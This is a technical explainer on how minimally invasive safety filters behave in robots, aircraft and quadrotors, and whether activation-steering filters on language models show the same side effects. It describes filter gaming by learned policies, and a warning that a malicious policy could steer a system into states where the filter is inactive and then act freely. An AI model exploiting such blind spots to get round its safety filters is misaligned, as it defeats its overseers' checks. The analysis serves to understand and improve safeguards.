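# Side effects of minimally invasive safety filters, and whether steered language models show them

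## Safety filters on robots and inside language models

A safety filter sits between a controller and the system it controls, passing safe actions through unchanged and changing unsafe ones. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) places the filter as the final layer before the physical system. Most of the filter's appeal comes from this position, because engineers can build one filter, prove properties of it, and put it behind any controller, including a human pilot or a neural network whose behaviour nobody can verify. A minimally invasive filter replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one.

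Engineers have fitted safety filters to cars, aircraft, spacecraft and walking robots, and have found that a filter can change how the whole system behaves even when it prevents every accident. The system may hover or shake at the edge of what the filter allows. A controller that learns with the filter in place may come to rely on it. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposed using such filters on generative AI, giving the example of an assistant whose filter amends cooking advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Researchers have since built filters that act on a language model's internal activations. It is an open question whether these filters have the same side effects as those on robots.

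### Proposed and executed actions

Control engineers describe a system by its state, the numbers that specify its condition at a particular moment. For a car on a track, these might be position, heading, speed and rate of turn. An action is whatever the controller can set, such as the acceleration. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and can be a hand-written controller or a trained neural network.

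In reinforcement learning, a program improves the policy by trial and error. Each action earns a numerical reward, and the program adjusts the policy to raise the expected total. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual formal version, which weights a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. The paper treats safety separately from reward. Some states are failures, and the policy must have zero probability of reaching them, however much reward it could earn by doing so.

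With a filter in the loop, the policy outputs a proposed action u₀, and the system receives an executed action u, which may differ from u₀.

The safe set is the set of states the system is allowed to be in, and its edge is the boundary. It is usually smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no brake can stop it in time, so its state is outside the safe set.

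A barrier function b turns this region into a number: b is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, built controllers that enforce a condition on b by solving a small optimisation problem in real time. Written as a filter, the problem is:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over all available actions u, subject to db/dt ≥ −αb.

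The first part keeps the executed action near the proposed one. The constraint limits how fast b may fall. Far inside the safe set, b is large and the limit is loose. On the boundary, b is zero and the constraint becomes db/dt ≥ 0, which rules out outward motion. The gain α, a positive number, sets how fast the filter lets the state approach the boundary. If the system always obeys the constraint, b stays at or above b(0)·exp(−αt), so a system that starts inside the safe set stays inside. This guarantee holds as long as the model of the system is accurate and every state in the safe set has at least one available action that satisfies the constraint.

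For many machines the action enters the equations of motion linearly. The optimisation is then a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a closed-form solution for the case with a single constraint and no limit on the size of u. If u₀ satisfies the constraint, the filter executes u₀. Otherwise it adds to u₀ the shortest correction that satisfies the constraint, which then holds with exact equality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same operation as a projection of a learned policy's action.

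### Three designs

Barrier-function filters solve the problem above at every control cycle. They need no backup controller, and their corrections vary smoothly as the state changes. But b is hard to find. Wang and colleagues note that no universal formula exists, and a valid b often marks out a smaller safe set than the machine could use. The constraint also slows the machine well before it reaches the boundary, even when a sharp stop at the last moment could still have kept it safe.

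Predictive filters check a future trajectory instead of using an explicit b. In the version from Wabersich and Zeilinger's *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), the filter plans a sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps. The planned states must respect all limits, and the last must lie in a small region already known to be safe, such as one around a stable resting position. Among the plans that qualify, the filter picks the one whose first action is closest to the proposed action, executes that first action, and plans again at the next step. If no plan qualifies, it follows the rest of the last qualifying plan. Their full version uses a model learned from data and tightens the limits to allow for the model's errors.

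A simplex filter switches completely to a backup controller when its monitor detects an imminent violation. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before its automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. To avoid interrupting a pilot who was awake and about to act, the designers measured when pilots would pull out of a dive themselves, and specified that a recovery should begin with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

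Strictly speaking, only the barrier-function and predictive designs are minimally invasive, because both minimise the distance between the executed and proposed actions. A predictive filter is not minimally invasive while it is falling back on an old plan. A simplex filter replaces the proposed action with one that may be very different. Looking ahead does not by itself make a filter minimally invasive. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews model predictive shielding, which simulates a future trajectory and then either accepts the proposed action unchanged or switches to the backup.

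Hobbs and colleagues use "minimally invasive" for the closest-action property, but also for a filter that intervenes only when absolutely necessary. A simplex filter can do very well by the second standard, which is why Wang and colleagues call switching at the boundary "least restrictive". A design that does well on the frequency of intervention may do badly on its size, or the reverse. In a simulation by Hobbs and colleagues, a vehicle accelerated from rest towards a wall. The simplex filter let it accelerate fully and then switched to full braking. The barrier filter reduced the acceleration gradually and was slightly more conservative because of the α term.

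### A cart and a wall

A cart moves along a line at the speed u its controller sets, so dx/dt = u, and there is a wall at x = 1. The natural barrier function is the distance left, b = 1 − x. Then db/dt = −u, and the constraint becomes u ≤ α(1 − x). This is a speed limit that shrinks as the cart nears the wall, and the filter executes the smaller of the proposed speed and the limit. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (Krstic, 2021) opens with the same system, but puts the wall at zero and uses a gain of 1.

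With α = 2, a cart at x = 0.5 has a speed limit of 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the filter reduces a proposed speed of 3 to 1. If the controller keeps proposing 3, the cart always moves at the limit, so the gap b to the wall follows db/dt = −2b, which gives b = 0.5·exp(−2t). The cart keeps approaching the wall without ever reaching it, and the gap is about 0.068 after one second and about 0.009 after two.

This is boundary riding, in which the system stays on or next to the boundary because the controller keeps pushing outward and the filter makes only the smallest correction needed. The point x = 1 is now a resting point of the combined system, although the controller alone has none because it always proposes 3.

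A higher gain lets the cart slow down later, but the cart still ends up at the wall. With α = 2, the speed limit drops to 3 at x = −0.5, so a cart travelling at 3 starts to slow down 1.5 units from the wall. With α = 10, it starts to slow down at x = 0.7, which is 0.3 units from the wall. Choi and colleagues describe a filter with a high gain as less restrictive and more short-sighted.

Sometimes the cart should be at the boundary. Suppose the reward is −(x − 1.2)², which is highest at x = 1.2, behind the wall. The best position the cart can safely reach is x = 1, where the reward is −0.04. If it stops at x = 0.9, the reward is only −0.09. A policy that keeps the cart at the boundary has therefore solved the problem correctly.

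It becomes a fault when the boundary is in the wrong place, or when the system needed the margin it has used up. If the real wall is at 0.99 instead of 1, the cart from the example hits it shortly before two seconds have passed. If the wall is in the right place but a draught that the filter doesn't account for adds 0.1 to the cart's speed, the cart settles at b = −0.05, permanently beyond the boundary. A cart that stayed in the middle of the track would have been safe in both cases. We therefore can't tell from the trajectory alone whether the behaviour is ideal or dangerous, because that depends on how far b can be trusted.

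Riding comes from correcting as little as possible, so a filter that corrects more can avoid it. Krstic shows that the barrier filter is optimal only from moment to moment, and that multiplying its correction by two or more makes it optimal over an infinite horizon, for an objective that counts both safety and closeness to the proposed action. When the cart is at x = 0.5, the ordinary correction is −2. Doubling it to −4 makes the executed speed 3 − 4 = −1, so the cart backs away from the wall. Under a steady push of 3 it comes to rest at x = 0.25, and a harder push leaves it even further from the wall. Such a filter keeps this margin by overruling the controller more than safety requires, which minimally invasive filters are designed to avoid.

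### Chattering, filter dependence and filter gaming

Chattering is rapid back-and-forth in the executed action as the controller and filter work against each other. Simplex filters are a likely place to find it. For example, the cart could have a backup controller that sets the speed to −1 whenever x is 0.95 or more, with time advancing in steps of 0.01 seconds. From x = 0.94, one step at speed 3 takes the cart to 0.97, and three steps at −1 bring it back to 0.94. The executed speed repeats the sequence 3, −1, −1, −1 for as long as the main controller keeps requesting speed 3. Hobbs and colleagues warn that on real hardware, chattering wears out actuators and makes the ride unpleasant. They suggest blending the two controllers near the boundary, or making the filter wait before it hands control back.

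A barrier filter varies smoothly in theory, but the theory assumes continuous time, and computers work in steps. With a gain of α = 2 and a step of 0.6 seconds, the cart at x = 0.5 moves at speed 1 for the whole step and ends at x = 1.1, past the wall at x = 1. The filter then sets the speed to −0.2, and the next step ends at x = 0.98. Shorter steps or a lower gain prevent this overshoot.

Boundary riding and chattering can happen to a controller that never changes. The other two effects concern controllers that learn.

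Filter dependence means that a policy's safety or performance drops when someone removes the filter that was in place during training. The cart example shows how this can happen. At x = 0.5, every proposed speed above 1 leads to the same executed speed, and so to the same next position and reward. Oh and colleagues write the reward in such training as r(s, φ(s, a)), where s is the state, a the proposed action and φ the filter, so the proposed action affects the reward only through the filter's output. Training therefore can't distinguish a policy that proposes 1 from a policy that proposes 3. The policy that proposes 3 works faultlessly with the filter, but without it the cart reaches the wall in a sixth of a second. This isn't a problem for a system that will always keep its filter, and Oh and colleagues assume the same filter in training and in use. Their proof concerns an idealised "perfect"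 filter that passes every safe action.

One remedy is a correction penalty. The designer subtracts λ times the difference between the proposed and executed actions from the reward, so that relying on the filter lowers the policy's reward. But the reward then depends on the filter's behaviour, which can introduce the last effect.

Filter gaming means that a policy earns reward by changing when or how the filter acts, rather than by doing the task safely. Suppose the designer of the chattering cart gives one point for each arrival at x = 0.95, intending to reward a single trip to the wall. The backup controller pulls the cart back after every arrival, so a policy that pushes constantly collects a point every four steps indefinitely. Gaming is not always easy to distinguish from caution. A policy that stays far from the wall so that it never incurs the correction penalty might be avoiding the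 task, or it might have learned the caution its designer wanted. Distinguishing the two requires checking whether the task still gets done.

### Hidden states, probes and steering

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes them through a series of layers, dozens in a large model. For each token, each layer computes a vector of activations, often several thousand numbers long, called the hidden state z. Because the layers mix in information from earlier tokens, z reflects the question and the answer so far, not only the token at that position.

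The model uses the hidden state at the top layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A 200-token answer takes 200 rounds and produces a sequence of 200 hidden states at each layer, which is why text generation can be compared to a robot's movement.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes z as input. Researchers collect hidden states from texts labeled, for example, harmful or harmless, and fit a weight vector w and an offset c so that w·z + c is positive for one label and negative for the other. The probe divides the space of hidden states in two with a flat surface. Running it takes very little extra compute, because the model has to compute z anyway.

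Activation steering changes z but not the model's weights. In the simplest form, a researcher adds one fixed vector to the hidden state at some layer, and the later layers compute from the altered state. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) object in *BarrierSteer* that this method is coarse, since the vector is the same in every context and can make the model less useful.

An activation-level filter both reads and changes a model's hidden state z. It acts only when a learned classifier places z outside a safe set, and then it changes z as little as its rule allows. If the classifier is a linear probe, the safe set has a flat boundary and the shortest way back is perpendicular to it, just as the cart filter's correction points straight away from the wall. BarrierSteer, the method of Tran and colleagues, is a filter of this kind. Its parts correspond to those of the cart example as follows.

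| Part | Cart | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | position x | hidden state z at one layer |
| Time step | a fraction of a second | one token |
| Controller | the program that sets the speed | the model itself, with fixed weights |
| Proposed action | speed u₀ | change in z since the previous token |
| Executed action | speed after the filter | change in z after steering |
| Barrier function | 1 − x | score from a learned classifier |
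| Safe set | everything short of the wall | hidden states that the classifier scores as safe |

### Where the match is loose

The position of a wall can be measured, whereas a language model's safe set is whatever a classifier has learned from coarse labels. In the training data of Tran and colleagues, each response has a single label, safe or unsafe, which is applied to the hidden state at every token. If a response turns harmful only in its last line, the hidden states from its harmless opening are labeled unsafe too. Tran and colleagues therefore make their guarantees conditional on the learned barrier capturing the intended property. A misplaced boundary is one of the two things that make boundary riding a fault.

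The dynamics are also unknown. An engineer can predict from physics how the cart will respond to a speed command. For the hidden state, Tran and colleagues use the change from the previous token to the current one as a local estimate of the motion, and treat z as though the filter could move it in any direction. What happens at the next token depends on a random draw and on everything the model has written so far. The model also both produces the proposed change and continues from the corrected state, whereas the cart's controller and the cart are separate. An engineer can reduce an oscillation in the cart by shortening the time step, but this is impossible in text because nothing comes between one token and the next.

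The filters also differ in when they act. The cart's filter starts to slow it long before the wall, while an activation-level filter pulls the hidden state back only after the classifier's score has crossed the threshold. A hidden state at the boundary may therefore be there because the filter has just moved it back from the unsafe side.

The last difference is that in reinforcement learning the policy changes constantly, and the filter affects which changes increase reward, while a language model in use has fixed weights unless someone chooses to train it. Boundary riding and chattering require only a running loop, so a frozen model with an activation-level filter could in principle show either. Filter dependence and filter gaming require training with the filter on. A filter added to a finished model provides neither a reward nor weight updates, however often it acts. Fine-tuning the model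 with steering active provides the updates, and reinforcement learning with steering active provides both.

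## Robots that stop at the edge: resting points created by the filter

Unlike the cart in front of its wall, a robot on a floor can usually drive around whatever is in its way. A minimally invasive filter can still hold it at the edge of an obstacle permanently. This can happen without any learning, and while the robot stays safe throughout. Control engineers call a resting point created by the filter a spurious or undesired equilibrium.

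### Behind a disc and behind an ellipse

A robot moves in a plane at whatever velocity its controller sets. Its goal is the origin, and the controller's proposed velocity at position (x, y) is −k(x, y), where k is a positive number. On its own, this controller drives the robot straight to the goal from anywhere. In this example, the robot starts at (5, 0), and a disc-shaped obstacle of radius 1, centered at (2, 0), lies directly between it and the goal.

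The robot drives along the axis, slows as the constraint tightens, and approaches the far face of the disc at (3, 0). There the constraint rules out any motion into the disc, and the proposed velocity, (−3k, 0), points straight into it. The filter removes only the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle, which here is all of it, so the executed velocity is zero. The robot halts 3 units from the goal while the controller keeps proposing a speed of 3k. As with the cart, changing the gain α doesn't move the resting point.

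How much this matters depends on how the robot moves when it is slightly off the axis. The following derivation applies only to this example. Off the axis, the proposed velocity has a small component along the surface, which the filter doesn't change. Because the proposed velocity points at the goal, this component moves the robot along the surface in whichever direction reduces its distance to the goal. The robot therefore slides back to (3, 0) and stays there if that point is closer to the goal than the surface points on either side, and escapes if it is farther away.

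The curvature of the surface decides between the two. Near (3, 0), a surface with radius of curvature R follows x ≈ 3 − y²/(2R), so the squared distance to the goal is

x² + y² ≈ 9 + (1 − 3/R)y².

Suppose the robot halts at the obstacle's edge, a distance of 3 from the goal, where the edge has radius of curvature R. Moving along the edge in either direction takes the robot farther from the goal if R is greater than 3 and closer if R is less than 3. In general, the obstacle traps the robot when its radius of curvature at the halting point exceeds the distance from there to the goal.

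For the disc, R is 1, and a small sideways displacement grows at the rate 2k. With k = 1, a robot on the surface that is 0.01 off the axis slides around the disc. It leaves the surface after about three seconds, near (1.5, 0.87), where the disc no longer blocks the straight line to the goal. On a real robot, sensor noise would be enough to start this sliding.

If the disc is replaced by an ellipse with the same centre, a half-width of 1 along the route and 3 across it, the far face is still at (3, 0), but R there is 3²/1 = 9. A sideways displacement now shrinks at the rate 2k/3, so a small disturbance doesn't free the robot. The ellipse also has two unstable resting points, near (2.25, 2.90) and (2.25, −2.90), which are its farthest points from the goal. A robot that touches the back of the ellipse anywhere between them slides to (3, 0) and stays there. If the gain is high, so that the filter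 acts only close to the surface, this happens to every robot that starts behind the ellipse within about 52 degrees of the axis. The robot's executed velocity settles at zero without chattering.

The trap also depends on what "closest" means. The filter above weights corrections in the x and y directions equally. Suppose the designer instead minimises the squared correction in x plus one ninth of the squared correction in y. The filter then pushes the robot directly away from the centre of the ellipse rather than perpendicular to the surface. A displacement from (3, 0) now grows at the rate 2k, as it did on the disc, so the robot no longer gets trapped there. Both filters protect the same safe set with the same α, and each is minimally invasive by its own measure of distance.

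Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, prove a general test for whether a halt on the boundary is stable. In their simulated example, where the system has no motion of its own, the test also reduces to the difference between the curvature of the obstacles and the curvature of the function that measures progress towards the goal. They also show that if a robot in a plane halts where two boundaries meet and both constraints are active, the halt is always stable. Two overlapping discs can therefore trap a robot in the notch between them, even if it would slide off either disc alone.

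### How common the traps are

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies controllers that reach the goal from every starting point without a filter. It proves that the filter can add resting points only on the boundary of the safe set, where its correction exactly cancels the motion under the controller. The locations of these points don't depend on α or on which barrier function the designer uses to describe the safe set.

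For a single bounded obstacle in a plane, each resting point is normally either stable or a saddle, which attracts the system along one direction and repels it along another. When every resting point is one of these two types, there is one more saddle than there are stable points, so the total is odd. The examples above fit this rule, since the disc has one saddle and the ellipse has two saddles and one stable point.

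The number of resting points is odd, so there is always at least one. The reason is geometric, since no continuous controller can safely bring a robot to the goal from every starting point around a bounded obstacle. At best, a designer can leave a single saddle point, which stops only robots that start on one curve, such as the axis behind the disc. A robot will almost never start exactly on that curve.

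A filter can also trap a robot when no obstacle stands between it and the goal. In one of Mestres, Chen and colleagues' examples, the safe set is the inside of a disc that contains the goal, so a straight line to the goal is safe from every starting point in the disc. But the controller takes a curved route. At (3, 3), on the edge of the disc, it outputs the velocity (9, 3), which points directly out of the disc. The filter cancels all of this velocity, so the robot stops there, and this resting point is stable.

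Testing the controller without the filter would not reveal such a problem. For a circular obstacle and a robot that can move in every direction, the paper constructs pairs of controllers that settle at the same rates on their own. With the filter added, one controller in each pair has a stable trap, while the other has only a saddle. Redesigning the controller doesn't always help. For one system with a single input and a U-shaped obstacle, every linear controller that would otherwise reach the goal has a stable trap inside the U.

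In three dimensions, the filtered system may keep moving without ever reaching the goal. Mestres, Chen and colleagues give an example with a spherical obstacle of radius 1, where the unfiltered system spirals in to the goal. With the filter on, one trajectory stays on the sphere's surface and circles its far side forever, on a ring with a radius of about 0.92. Again, no choice of b or α removes this loop. In a plane, a high enough α rules out such loops.

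### What the constraint does not measure

A robot that halts is at least easy to notice. A filter can also hold one quantity within its limit while another grows without bound. Choi and colleagues show this with a system of three numbers, where u is the action:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u, dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + x₂ + a·x₃.

The safety rule requires x₁ to stay at or above zero and places no limit on x₃. Because u affects x₁ only through x₂, the filter applies the barrier condition in two stages. With the gains in the example, this keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ from becoming negative. Their sum, 3x₁ + x₂, drives x₃, so under the filter it can push x₃ up but never down.

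When a = −1, x₃ decays by itself, and the filtered system settles at its target with x₃ at 3.75. When a = 1, x₃ grows by itself as soon as it is positive. Only a negative push could bring it back, and the filter blocks negative pushes, so x₃ grows without limit whatever the controller outputs. Without the filter, the same controller brings all three numbers to their targets in both cases. Choi and colleagues conclude that a designer must not use the filter when a = 1.

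Choi and colleagues adapt their general condition from the older idea of a minimum phase system, in which the rest of the state settles while a controller holds the measured quantity at zero. A filter only keeps b from going negative, so the rest of the state receives pushes of one sign. They ask whether these pushes are enough to make the rest of the state settle. For a linear system with one input, they are enough only if it would settle without any push.

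Meeting the condition shows that a well-behaved controller exists, but not that every controller behind the filter will behave well. In the paper's simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the filter must keep the pole within 60 degrees of upright. The system meets the condition, but with a plain filter the cart drifts away even though the pole stays within its limit. A controller designed to stop the drift still fails with a gain of 2, because the filtered part of the system responds too slowly, but it works with a gain of 10.

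Mestres, Mousavi and Ames (2026), in *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems*, turn these observations into tests that an engineer can run before switching anything on. They assume that the system is linear, that the safe set has one flat boundary, and that the controller reaches the goal from everywhere when unfiltered. The system then follows one matrix while the filter is inactive and another while it is active. The eigenvalues of the second matrix say how fast different components of the motion grow or decay, and they answer most of the questions:

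- If none of the eigenvalues is zero, the goal is the only resting point exactly when the number of positive real eigenvalues is even.
- If there is any positive real eigenvalue, some trajectories run off to infinity, and they can do so along the boundary without ever becoming unsafe.
- If every component decays, and the product of the two matrices has no negative real eigenvalue, the system reaches the goal from every start.

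With only one input, the first two results don't depend on the controller, on α, or on how the filter measures the size of a correction, so an engineer could change them only by changing the constraint or the machine. The tests don't cover the case where the active matrix produces growing oscillations. In simulations of two such systems with three state variables, one always reached the goal, while some trajectories of the other diverged.

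*Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) extends the analysis to several flat boundaries and explains why α has so little influence. While a given set of constraints is active, α sets how quickly the system approaches their boundaries. Any instability occurs along the boundaries, and α does not affect its growth rate.

However, α can affect which starts are in danger. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete analysis of linear systems with two state variables and one flat boundary. When the active matrix is unstable, the filter creates a saddle on the boundary. The paper's main example is a lightly damped system, which swings back and forth as it settles. At a gain of 0.20, measured relative to the system's natural frequency,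 only starts inside a closed loop around the goal return to the goal, and those just outside the loop escape. Raising the gain enlarges the loop until it touches the saddle at about 0.296. Above that value, the saddle remains but the loop no longer exists, and the curve of starts that lead into the saddle limits which starts succeed.

### Getting the robot off the boundary

One way to deal with traps is to change the controller and leave the filter as it is. Mestres, Mousavi and Ames use a standard kind of optimisation problem to search for a linear controller that passes their third test. They checked the method on a model of a mid-size aircraft at 25,000 feet with a limit on its roll rate, where a conventional controller already passed the test. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a method for training the controller with the filter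 in place. In its example with a circular obstacle, the initial controller had a stable halt on the obstacle that trapped trajectories from some starting points. After training, every simulated trajectory reached the goal. The paths suggest that one unstable halt remained, as the counting rule requires.

Another remedy is to add a second constraint to the filter. Choi and colleagues did this for a cart and pole with an extra motor. The controller used the motor to bring the pole to 55 degrees, but overshot the 60-degree limit on the way. A plain filter prevented the overshoot by pushing the cart, which kept its momentum and drifted away. With a second constraint that made the cart's position and speed settle, the pole reached 55 degrees safely and the cart stayed put.

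Han, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Eliminating Persistent Boundary Residence via Matrosov-Type Auxiliary Functions*, use a second constraint to stop the system from lingering at the boundary. Simply requiring b to increase whenever the system is there wouldn't work for some machines, because they can't always increase it. For example, a wheeled robot facing along the surface of an obstacle can't change b at that moment, whatever its speed.

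Han and colleagues instead choose an auxiliary function W of the state, whose value must always lie between −M and M. Near the boundary, W must change at a rate of at least η. Its rate can't change sign without passing through zero, so W either keeps rising or keeps falling while the system stays near the boundary. It can change by at most 2M, so no single stay can last longer than 2M/η. The proof also assumes that b is an ordinary barrier function and that the system stays in a bounded region. The result doesn't rule out later returns to the boundary or guarantee that the system will reach the goal.

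For a robot that sets its own velocity, they take W to be the robot's angle around the centre of the obstacle, and require it to increase at 0.8 radians per second at the surface. The requirement weakens with distance. For the ellipse above, this would change the halted robot's velocity from (0, 0) to (0, 0.8). The robot would move along the surface and pass the upper unstable point in under two seconds. The controller's proposed velocity would then carry it around the end.

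Han and colleagues simulated three kinds of robot with a circular obstacle of radius 1.5. The first was the robot just described. With a standard controller, some of its trajectories ended on the obstacle, and with the added constraint they reached the goal. The second robot sets its acceleration instead of its velocity, and W is its direction of motion. It got past a fixed obstacle and a slowly moving one. The third drives forwards and turns, like a wheeled robot. The ordinary filter controls only its forward speed, so in several trajectories the robot drove up to the obstacle and stopped there. The added constraint made it turn near the obstacle's surface, and it reached the goal.

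The simulations are more convincing than the claim that the theorem covers them. The theorem requires a smooth W, but an angle used as W jumps by a full turn somewhere, so the time limit doesn't rule out a robot that circles the obstacle repeatedly. For the robot that sets its acceleration, the required turning rate also falls to zero as the robot slows down, so it is lowest when the robot has almost stopped, which is the case the method is meant to fix. The wheeled robot avoids both problems only if it can turn as fast as the constraint requires, and the paper places no limit on its turning rate.

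The resulting filter is no longer minimally invasive near the boundary. The wheeled robot's filter still picks the closest action that satisfies both constraints, and beyond a set distance from the obstacle it is identical to the ordinary filter. Within that distance, it also changes safe actions that don't turn the robot fast enough. This tradeoff is reasonable when the robot is stuck behind an obstacle, but the filter would also push a robot away from a goal that lies on the boundary.

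## A quadrotor that shakes at the boundary

A system that a filter holds at the boundary of its safe set can shake there instead of coming to rest. In one series of flights, a small quadrotor's thrust jumped up and down at this boundary, even though the controller behind the filter proposed a constant thrust throughout. Two calculations with the cart show simpler ways to produce such shaking.

### Two carts that shake

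A computer that updates the cart's speed limit, αb, every Δt seconds holds it for the whole step. If the controller always proposes more than the limit, the cart covers a distance of αb·Δt in one step, and the remaining gap is

b(next) = (1 − αΔt)·b.

The cart's behavior depends on the product αΔt. Below 1, the gap shrinks at every step and never changes sign. At 1.5, each step multiplies the gap by −0.5, so a gap of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, then −0.125. The cart crosses the wall, backs out and crosses again, with swings that halve each time. Above 2, each swing is larger than the last. If the controller has a top speed, the swings stop growing once the limit exceeds that speed, but the cart still doesn't settle.

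To avoid crossing the wall, the cart needs a time step of at most 0.5 seconds when α = 2 and at most 0.1 seconds when α = 10. The high gain that lets the cart brake late therefore requires a faster computer. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) includes this limit on the step in the barrier condition, which requires the drop in b that the filter allows in one step to be smaller than b.

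*An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that one adaptive filter stopped chattering with a shorter time step, though every digital controller has a minimum time step.

A simplex filter can chatter without crossing the wall. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) gives a common switching rule, which executes the proposed action if the state one step later is safe and the backup action otherwise. Suppose the controller proposes a speed of +1, the backup is −1 and Δt is 0.1. From x = 0.9, the proposed speed takes the cart to x = 1.0, which is in the safe set, so the filter allows the step. Another step forward would end at 1.1, so the backup takes the cart back to 0.9. The cart alternates between these two positions forever. With a step of 0.01, it would move a tenth as far, but its speed would switch between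 +1 and −1 ten times as often.

### Where the action has no effect on b

The quadrotor shook for a less obvious reason, involving the relative degree of b. The relative degree is the number of times one must differentiate b with respect to time before the action appears. If the controller sets the cart's speed, the distance to the wall has relative degree one, because db/dt = −u. If the controller sets the acceleration instead, the relative degree is two, because the action affects the distance only by changing the speed. A standard barrier filter constrains db/dt, so it needs a relative degree of one.

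A designer can try to arrange this by including the speed v in the barrier function. For a cart that sets its acceleration, take b = 1 − x² − v². The safe set is then a disc in the plane of position and speed, and the cart must move more slowly the farther it is from the centre. Differentiating gives

db/dt = −2v(x + u).

The action now appears in the first derivative, except where v = 0. There, db/dt is zero whatever the action, so every action satisfies the constraint and the filter passes every proposed action unchanged. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls the filter inactive in such a state.

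Suppose the cart is at rest on the boundary, x = 1, with α = 2 and a step of 0.1 seconds, and the controller always proposes an acceleration of +1. The filter passes the first proposal. One step later, the cart is at x = 1.005 and moving outward at a speed of 0.1, so it has left the safe set. The action now affects b again, and the filter brakes with an acceleration of −1.21. The cart then drifts inward at about 0.02, and the filter passes +1 again. The next executed accelerations are −1.39, +1, −1.65 and +1.

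The filter can also fail this way when v is close to 0. The action's effect on db/dt is proportional to v, so a slow cart can accelerate hard without changing db/dt much. At b = 0.02 and v = 0.001, the constraint allows accelerations of up to 19.

This chattering persists even on a faster computer. On the boundary at x = 1, a cart with the slightest outward speed must brake at −1 or harder, while one with the slightest inward speed may accelerate at +1. Because there is no gradual transition between the two, shorter time steps make the switches smaller but more frequent. Brunke and colleagues simulated a similar system with a one-millisecond step and a controller that always proposed −0.1. The executed action ranged from −3.20 to 2.04, and the system left its safe set.

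Choosing a different smooth shape doesn't help either. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2025) show in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Incorrect Relative Degree Assumptions* that inactive states are unavoidable when one smooth b describes a bounded safe set and the action enters the equations of motion in the same way everywhere. In two dimensions, this is because the boundary is a closed curve, which must somewhere run parallel to the direction in which the action pushes. The same is true of every curve of constant b inside the set.

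An earlier version of that paper, *Preventing Unconstrained CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024), also warns that a malicious policy could steer the system to an inactive state and then apply any action. It adds that if engineers learn b or the system model from data, each update can move the inactive states, so they have to check for them again.

### One barrier function against two

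For the 2024 flights, Brunke and colleagues used a Crazyflie 2.1, a 33-gram quadrotor, and stabilised it so that it moved only up and down. The filter was meant to keep it from falling to the floor. The safe set was an ellipse in height and vertical speed, whose lowest point was about 25 centimetres above the floor. The quadrotor hovered at about 1.25 metres before the controller began proposing a thrust 5% below what hovering requires.

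The quadrotor left the safe set both with and without the filter. With the filter on, the executed thrust varied rapidly between 14% below the hovering level and 37% above it. At times the filter pushed the quadrotor down harder than the controller had proposed. This is possible because the ellipse limits upward speed too. When the quadrotor is just outside the set and drifting slowly upwards, the constraint can require a downward push to slow it.

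The later study compared one barrier function with two. A quadrotor that could also pitch and fly sideways had to follow a path that curved down to a height of 0.3 metres and then continued level. Both safe sets had their lowest point at about 0.325 metres, so the path went about 2.5 centimetres too low. Both flights used the same controller, a gain of 3 and an update rate of 60 times a second. With one barrier function, the quadrotor left the safe set and its thrust and trajectory oscillated, but with two it stayed inside. Brunke and colleagues don't count the violations or measure the oscillation, so the comparison shows that the second function helped but not by how much.

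The cart that sets its acceleration shows why two functions work. The 2024 version of the paper simulated this system with

b₁ = 1 − 0.5x² − 0.3(v + 1.3)² and b₂ = 1 − 0.5x² − 0.3(v − 1.3)².

Each function describes an ellipse, and the safe set is their overlap, a lens with its tips at v = 0 and x ≈ ±0.99. The action affects b₁ except at v = −1.3, and b₂ except at v = 1.3. Both values are outside the lens, which only reaches speeds of about 0.53. Everywhere inside the lens, b₁ sets an upper limit on the acceleration and b₂ sets a lower one. At a tip, both limits are zero, so with the second function added, a cart that the controller pushes there stops (boundary riding) instead of chattering.

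In that simulation, the controller always proposed an action of −0.1. With a single barrier function, the executed action switched rapidly between −0.1 and 0.3, even at 10,000 updates a second, but this chattering didn't occur with two barrier functions. In the 2025 version, the controller's proposed action was ten times as large, and the single-function filter also let the system leave the safe set.

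### How short the time step must be

Brunke and colleagues also derive a time step that guarantees safety. Between updates, the executed action stays the same while the state keeps changing. Let F be the fastest rate at which the state can change, and let L bound how sharply the equations of motion vary from one state to another. During a step, the state can then move by at most

(F/L)·(exp(LΔt) − 1).

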